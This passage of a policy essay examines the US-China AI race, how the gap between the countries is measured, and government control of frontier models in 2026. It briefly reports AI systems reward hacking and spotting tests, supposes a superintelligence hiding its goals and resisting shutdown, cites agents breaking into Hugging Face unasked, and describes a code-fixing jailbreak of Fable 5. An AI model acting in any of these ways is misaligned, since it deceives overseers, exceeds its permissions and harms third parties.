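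Stanford relied on the Arena website's blind votes between pairs of answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* gives the scores behind the headline figure of 2.7%: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a percentage of an Elo rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the gap would become 8.4% without a single vote changing. Only the difference of 39 points matters. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the better model with probability

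1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So Claude would win about 56 votes in 100 on Arena. In late November 2026 the best American and Chinese models were again 39 points apart. Several models can answer most questions on Arena well, so they could get close votes and still differ greatly on hard problems.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. In its data up to December 2025, the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Because new models raise scores in jumps, the size of the gap depends on which American model a Chinese one is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the gap can be measured from the nearest model above, from the nearest below, or between smooth curves fitted to both countries' scores, and prefers the curves. Kimi K2.6,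 which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Moonshot was therefore eight months behind measured from GPT-5 and five measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi's score alone, 148 to 159, includes both American scores.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months since January. This shorter figure is often quoted, but it compares open and closed models rather than countries, although Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models. The lag also looks longer when measured in points. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Stanford found that the gap between open and closed models on Arena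 had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

In November 2026, Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. His estimate is the broadest, and its range includes Epoch's average, CAISI's figure for DeepSeek and Sacks's six to nine months. It isn't obvious how Amodei's interests would bias his estimate, since a long lead helps his case for slowing down and a short one helps his case for export controls.

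Estimates of the American lead based on public releases may all be too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It adds about two months to the American lead to account for this, though that figure is one author's guess. The difference would also mean that the country behind spends less time testing, which is roughly what race models predict.

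The lead would probably be longer if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. ChinaTalk reports an estimate of this effect by IFP, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese, which on past trends should alone put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation (training on another model's outputs) cuts this lead by half, to 6.5 months. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, but Chinese companies have attempted distillation on a large scale. In one campaign that came to light in September 2026, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. To the extent that distillation works, Chinese progress depends on how fast American companies release new models to learn from.

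Few politicians cite any of these numbers for long. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks that many Americans are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock and suspect that China has some advantage that benchmarks don't capture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China lacks the chips to use the rest for AI. Qian mainly objects that people treat the Chinese government's published ambitions as achievements.

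### The missile gap

Americans made the same mistake after the original Sputnik, when they overestimated Soviet missile forces. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, American intelligence analysts warned that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, after new spy satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead.

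Analysts today have better evidence, since anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models. None of the estimates above puts China ahead. The missile gap is more like the arguments Qian describes than like Epoch's index. The correction in 1961 came too late to stop the race. The United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had been behind all along, built enough in response to overtake it by about 1970.

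## The dispute over whether countries should race

By most estimates, the United States is several months ahead of China in AI. Some people want it to try to stay ahead because they think the lead is valuable and easy to lose. Others think trying to keep the lead could end in war or a catastrophe caused by AI, or could push China into a race it hasn't really entered.

### The case for staying ahead

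Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. Whoever built it first could then do decades of military research in a few years. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had better sensors and guided weapons and, by his count, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a dictatorship with such a lead might rule permanently.

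Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes AI safer. If two countries are nearly even, neither can risk stopping when a system misbehaves. A country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. The United States could also use such a lead to negotiate international safety rules.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

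Amodei, whose company also campaigns for caution, makes the case for racing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. A country three years behind, he writes, might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join later if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would.

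The plan depends on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. In 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity that year and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic said Chinese developers had nevertheless stayed close because of smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation.

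The weakest step in this case is from a better model to military domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. Amodei puts the current gap at six to 12 months, so his example of swordsmen, which assumes a three-year gap, is a poor guide to what would happen if China drew slightly ahead.

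### Why critics think racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give the winner decisive military power, a country has a strong reason to race, but a rival that believes this has a strong reason to attack before that country finishes. Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and a government that won could use its new power against its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. As in Fudenberg and Koh's assurance game, each would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do so.

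Amodei accepts part of the point about domestic power. His January 2026 essay drew absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But the essay doesn't bind a government that has won the race.

A government that expects only a modest advantage from AI escapes the trap. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum address that case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, partly because spies might soon copy its advances. If they are right, there is less to win, while racing still raises the risk of accidents and nuclear instability. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who expected the winner to dominate. It is less convincing against a government that wants better AI to defend its own computer networks, since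 that can be worth having even if it doesn't let the government dominate others.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) divides the danger of racing into three risks. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees which. By itself this is a weak reason not to race, because a country can also fall behind by not racing. It matters mainly if American racing would make China try harder.

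The second risk is war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and may tempt a weaker state to automate its decisions about launching nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might enter a confrontation believing it would win. If one side feared that the other would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might strike first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis. Rendall and colleagues admit reasons for doubt, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research.

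The third risk they describe is losing control of AI. AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward during training, and the best ones can often tell when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them and to resist being switched off. Racing cuts the time available to solve this problem, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. An uncontrollable system would endanger even the country that won the race.

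It is unclear how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI posed either a large existential risk or none. They also rely on a survey of AI researchers from the same year, in which 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. The survey predates today's models, and AI can seek power without gaining it.

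### What Beijing wants

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. If officials believed there was a race, they might neglect safety and stop cooperating with the other side, which would then have to respond. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors are technology companies, which can use the story to argue against regulation.

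China's published policy mostly supports him. Its AI Plus programme has targets for how widely people use AI but none for reaching superintelligence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that after DeepSeek released R1, Beijing increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its spread at home and continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

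China's chip purchases also suggest that it is preparing for a long competition. Trump was willing to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, but Beijing avoided them to develop its own chip industry, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have bought as many as it could.

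There is also evidence on the other side. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing "general AI" and preventing its risks, though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke of building superintelligence. The state could adopt these companies' aims later. It could also be running a secret programme, but one large enough to win would need much of China's computing power, which is only about a tenth of the world's.

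China's standards agency and its internet regulator have warned that AI may escape human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models. The association is better evidence that the Chinese government wants to take part in talks on AI safety than that the government restrains China's own developers.

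China's response to the calls for pacing in September 2026 is the most recent test. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capability, with global coordination as the last of three steps (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He also asked the United States not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

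Most of the Chinese criticism was about the chip controls and who would be in charge, and much less was about caution itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained in the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, more neutrally, what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power.

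But in these reports neither the ministries nor the state newspapers offered to slow Chinese models. A country that is behind has a reason to reject terms that would keep it behind, and state newspapers may not reveal what its leaders would accept in private. "Safety" can also mean different things. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An agreement to keep AI under human control would do little to reduce that threat. The two governments agreed later in September to hold talks on AI.

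There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed China's aims. Beijing's greater interest in AI in 2025 followed a success by a Chinese company. American chip controls have probably had more effect than speeches because they gave China another reason to build its own chips, though China had wanted to do that since at least 2015. On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore convincing about superintelligence, but China clearly competes with the United States for economic and military strength.

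### Would anyone spend a lead on caution?

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's argument. The United States started it out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but the Americans kept going at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The United States was then the only nuclear power for four years. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused.

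AI companies have sometimes been more cautious when ahead. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, which no public model could match at the time. Anthropic's current rules commit the company to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors.

The American government has so far treated its lead in AI mainly as something to protect. In January 2025 the Trump administration stopped requiring developers to report large training runs. In September 2026 Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A government that fears losing any of its lead won't slow down to make AI safer, however long that lead is.

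Even a more willing government could not gain more time by slowing down than the length of its country's lead without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to half its usual speed while China carries on as before. The gap closes by half a month each month, so China catches up after 18 months. In that time the United States makes nine months' worth of progress, which leaves it nine extra months for safety work. If it slowed more sharply, it would gain the same nine months sooner. Any months of the lead it keeps for security can't be used for caution.

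Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates the American lead at six to 12 months, so even a one-year delay would use it up. This is why he wants both to slow down and to keep the lead "as large as possible". He thinks his measures against China could widen it significantly over the next three to five years. However, NDTV describes several obstacles. China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need, and Chinese companies can rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

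The limit is less strict if Chinese developers depend on American models. The newsletter essay *America First* argues, partly from a researcher's rough estimate, that slowing American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If China slowed to three-quarters of its usual speed whenever the United States slowed to half, the nine-month gap would take 36 months to close. The United States would make 18 months' worth of progress in that time and gain 18 months for safety work. Nobody knows how strong the dependence is, but it could determine whether Amodei's plan is feasible.

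A longer American lead over China also doesn't solve the problem of competition among American companies, which decide for themselves how fast to go. If OpenAI slowed down alone, Anthropic and Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Amodei's second step is therefore coordination among frontier developers in democracies, and he says some useful forms of it are legally difficult without government support.

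### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They expect a state to sabotage any rival it sees rushing to build superintelligence. Knowing this in advance should deter the rival from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

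The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If that failed, the attacker could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these threats clear to one another, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also warn that without restraint, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because they feared falling behind.

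The proposal's strength is that it doesn't require trust. A government that doesn't want to slow down might still do so if it expected an attack. But the attacker must know when to act. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a decisive improvement in AI might happen inside a data centre that has been running for a year. An attacker that strikes early risks a war over an ordinary training run, but one that waits for proof may be too late. Sabotage also might not achieve much, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places.

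The United States also has the better AI models, which are increasingly useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefence. China might therefore find it harder to sabotage American projects than the United States would find it to sabotage Chinese ones. The country with less to fear from sabotage is the one most likely to reach superintelligence first. Bombing would remain possible, but few leaders would want to carry out that threat against a nuclear-armed state.

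Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this kind of deterrence already described relations between the leading powers. Amodei's essay and China's response give some reason to doubt this. Amodei wrote openly in September 2026 that AI had begun to build better AI across the industry, which is close to what should alarm a rival most. China's public replies were about containment and chips, with no reported threat to attack a data centre. This is only weak evidence against the claim that deterrence already exists, because covert sabotage might look like an ordinary fault.

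### Could anyone check an agreement?

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. For a treaty to hold, rivals would need to detect cheating quickly and be able to catch up, and the cheater's advantage would have to be small enough for them to survive until they did. Rendall and colleagues also doubt whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to monitor.

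Arms control has worked better when the weapons were easy to see. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while expanding a secret weapons programme. AI falls in between. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, but an outsider can't see whether it is running existing models for customers or training a new one.

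Amodei's first step would give outside evaluators the kind of access inside companies that an employee has, so they could see what an inspector looking at buildings would miss. An American company can accept evaluators from a group like METR, but the Chinese government seems much less likely to give American evaluators that access, or the American government to give it to Chinese ones. An agreement limited to the largest training runs would require less intrusion but make cheating easier.

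A country that knows enough about a rival's project to sabotage it at the right moment probably knows enough to check compliance with most agreements. If verification is impossible, deterrence through the threat of sabotage will often fail for the same reason. The main exception is secret intelligence, which a government may be willing to use to choose a target but not to reveal as proof of a violation.

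Some kinds of cooperation need no inspection. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. Rendall and colleagues likewise suggest sharing alignment research, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so a government might hesitate to share them.

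### A race to the top

In another answer to the claim that competition makes AI less safe, Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and so create a race to the top. In such a race, a developer shows that a safeguard works and doesn't ruin the business, and customers, employees and regulators then press its rivals to copy it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits this account, although claims about Anthropic's influence come mainly from Anthropic itself.

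It is less clear that customers reward safety. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and, by one estimate, had more revenue than OpenAI later that year, but its customers may have chosen it for its coding tools. The companies that did best in Stanford's transparency index sell mainly to businesses, so some buyers may reward transparency. However, Tom's Hardware reported that many users had shifted from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

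Customers have the most reason to pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, and it can switch to another developer. It gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to build a weapon, and may resent the filter if it blocks legitimate work. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows that customers can even prefer a model that is bad for them. Competition for customers should therefore improve reliability and privacy more than it reduces catastrophic risk.

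Employees may care more about those risks. Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer has a commercial reason to keep the ones who worry about the risks. But rivals will most readily copy safeguards that cost them little. Even Anthropic promises to match better safeguards only up to a certain cost, and a long delay to a profitable model would usually exceed it.

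## Governments seek access to and control over the strongest models, 2026

Anthropic withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026, although no law required it to. It published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says the company considered the model too good at cyberattacks for a broad release to be responsible. Anthropic instead offered it to selected technology companies through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before less careful developers had equally capable models.

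The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. No earlier model had done this, but Mythos Preview succeeded in only three of ten attempts, and nobody was defending the network.

Most other public bodies had no access, and governments, central banks and financial regulators began asking for it. A banking supervisor can't judge how exposed its banks are to such a model without testing it or seeing someone else's test results. Few of these bodies could demand anything from Anthropic, which wasn't selling the model in their countries. Anthropic, a private company, was therefore deciding which institutions could start repairing their software first.

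Some people suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. That suspicion is harder to justify for Mythos Preview because the British institute and the partners could check Anthropic's claims about the model. Anthropic also had a large business by 2026 and was keeping its best product from most of its customers, although the partners were the kind of customers it would have wanted anyway.

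### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By April 2026 Anthropic was suing the US government over a different restriction. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the department was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block uses it disliked. The officials asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes".

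Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules but refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to run them.

The department could fairly reply that it already had rules on autonomous weapons and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. It isn't publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. But its rules require human judgement about the use of force, and a commander can exercise that judgement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The department can also change the rules, provided it tells Congress within 30 days. So Anthropic's refusal covered something the department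 might lawfully do later.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it, and move to other suppliers within six months. Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The episode is unusually direct evidence that a developer can lose business to a rival by keeping a restriction, although the government was also punishing Anthropic.

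Anthropic went to court on 9 March. The government had relied on two laws, so there were two cases, and they ended differently:

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
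| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The department can order contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in its contracts |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The appeals court found no causal link between the company's public statements and its exclusion, and attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court held that the department had skipped procedures the law requires before such an order, but that the error was harmless.

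The appeals court also held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of every developer that sells a model to the department. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If the majority's reading stands, any developer that insists on a safety restriction in a military contract could lose far more than the contract.

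Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the split between the two courts also helps Anthropic. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

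### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In the Pentagon dispute, the government objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much. In June, it objected that people could get around the safeguards on another Anthropic model. These complaints are compatible, since a government may want to use a model freely itself while strictly limiting everyone else's use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to make sure it complied.

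The government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign can quickly obey an order to cut off foreigners only by cutting off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

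The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reported that the company described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Such a request can also help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker who learns of the flaw can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

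Anthropic said the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the American government and the British institute had taken part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. It said nobody had found a complete way round the safeguards, and it doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It also said new releases would practically stop if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

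The comparison with GPT-5.5 is Anthropic's best argument, and it follows the reasoning of the competitor clauses. The government did not publish the method, so outsiders could not test the comparison. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from the company it ordered to act.

Of all government actions on AI in this period, the suspension comes closest to meeting all three conditions for panic. Officials acted within three days of the launch, the evidence they described to Anthropic was thin, and they lifted the order after about 18 days. But they may have had intelligence they didn't share, and they may have lifted the order because Anthropic had met their concern, as Italy's regulator did with ChatGPT in 2023. Lifting the order wouldn't amount to regret in either case.

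Export control law was also an odd tool for this purpose. It exists to keep technology from foreigners, so an official can use it quickly and without a published safety standard, but it can't require that a model be safe for Americans to use. However, a ban on foreign employees does restrict how a developer uses a model internally, which most rules on AI releases don't.

### How GPT-5.6 got its clearance

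OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. OpenAI had told officials in advance what the new models could do, and at their request it limited the first release to a small group. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* describes the group as about 20 partners approved by Washington. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, relaying Reuters, says that OpenAI disclosed the partners' names to the government, so it is unclear how much say officials had in choosing them.

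Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month. According to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*, it set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days of review before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI held back its public launch while those partners were already using the model. Officials therefore seem to have obtained more by asking than the order provided for.

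CAISI, the American testing institute, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department then cleared the model, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called it the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

Nobody outside the process could say what tests GPT-5.6 had passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* noted that the binding release standards called for in Trump's order still didn't exist. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a TechCrunch article, with comments from CSET's Mina Narayanan, on how little the government revealed about its evaluation of Sol and Fable. Without known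 criteria, developers can't prepare for an evaluation, and the public can't tell whether officials held two competitors to the same standard.

OpenAI published more about its own tests than the government did about the official ones. It said that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, stayed below OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, or the equivalent, to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many situations.

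OpenAI complained that the delay kept the best tools from people who needed them and said such access should not become standard practice, but it complied. The arrangement was voluntary, but officials had just shown with Fable 5 that they could take a model off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Waiting also put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than usual, because its main rival's new model was unavailable for the first few days. When a government delays every leading developer in the same way, it removes much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, though Washington did so here by two unrelated routes and probably didn't plan it.

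The launch also gives a rough indication of how long a head start Project Glasswing gave its partners. On 26 June OpenAI said that Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while producing roughly a third as much text. That was 80 days after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The head start may have been longer on harder tasks, since a benchmark chosen by OpenAI is weak evidence that the two models were equally dangerous. But 80 days isn't long for a large organisation to find flaws in old software, fix them and distribute the fixes.

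### A statement, a dialogue and an accord

Press reports in August described a US government plan to vet new models. The agreement that companies and the White House signed in September was still voluntary, and other governments made the strongest demands that month.

On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories wanted the law to require companies to test models before launch, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also suggested that UN members consider creating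 a body that would verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign, so the statement lacked the governments with the most direct authority over the leading developers. A country without such a developer gives up little by asking for compulsory tests. The statement makes more sense as a response to the fear of falling behind. The EU already requires tests of the strongest models, and keeping that rule would put it at less of a disadvantage if others adopted it too.

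Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They stressed how important AI was to their countries but did not agree on any safety protocols, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Axios reported that on 25 September the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and regular talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

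The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree on limits. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might well mistake it for an attack by the United States, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Each side would only have to believe the other's explanation of the accident, which is easier than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory.

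On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The outside auditor is the main improvement on the outside testing that companies promised President Biden in 2023, because an auditor can also check whether a company followed its own procedures. This check is useful given that former OpenAI employees have complained about rushed tests. But if the company writes the procedures, it may pass the audit by following weak ones. As Gan objected, the Accord also doesn't limit speed.

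Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The Force has a 120-day deadline, which falls on about 1 February 2027 if counted from Clayton's appointment, so in December it is too early to judge the Force by its results. CAISI is part of a standards agency, but an intelligence chief leads the Force, which suggests that the White House sees frontier AI chiefly as a matter of national security.

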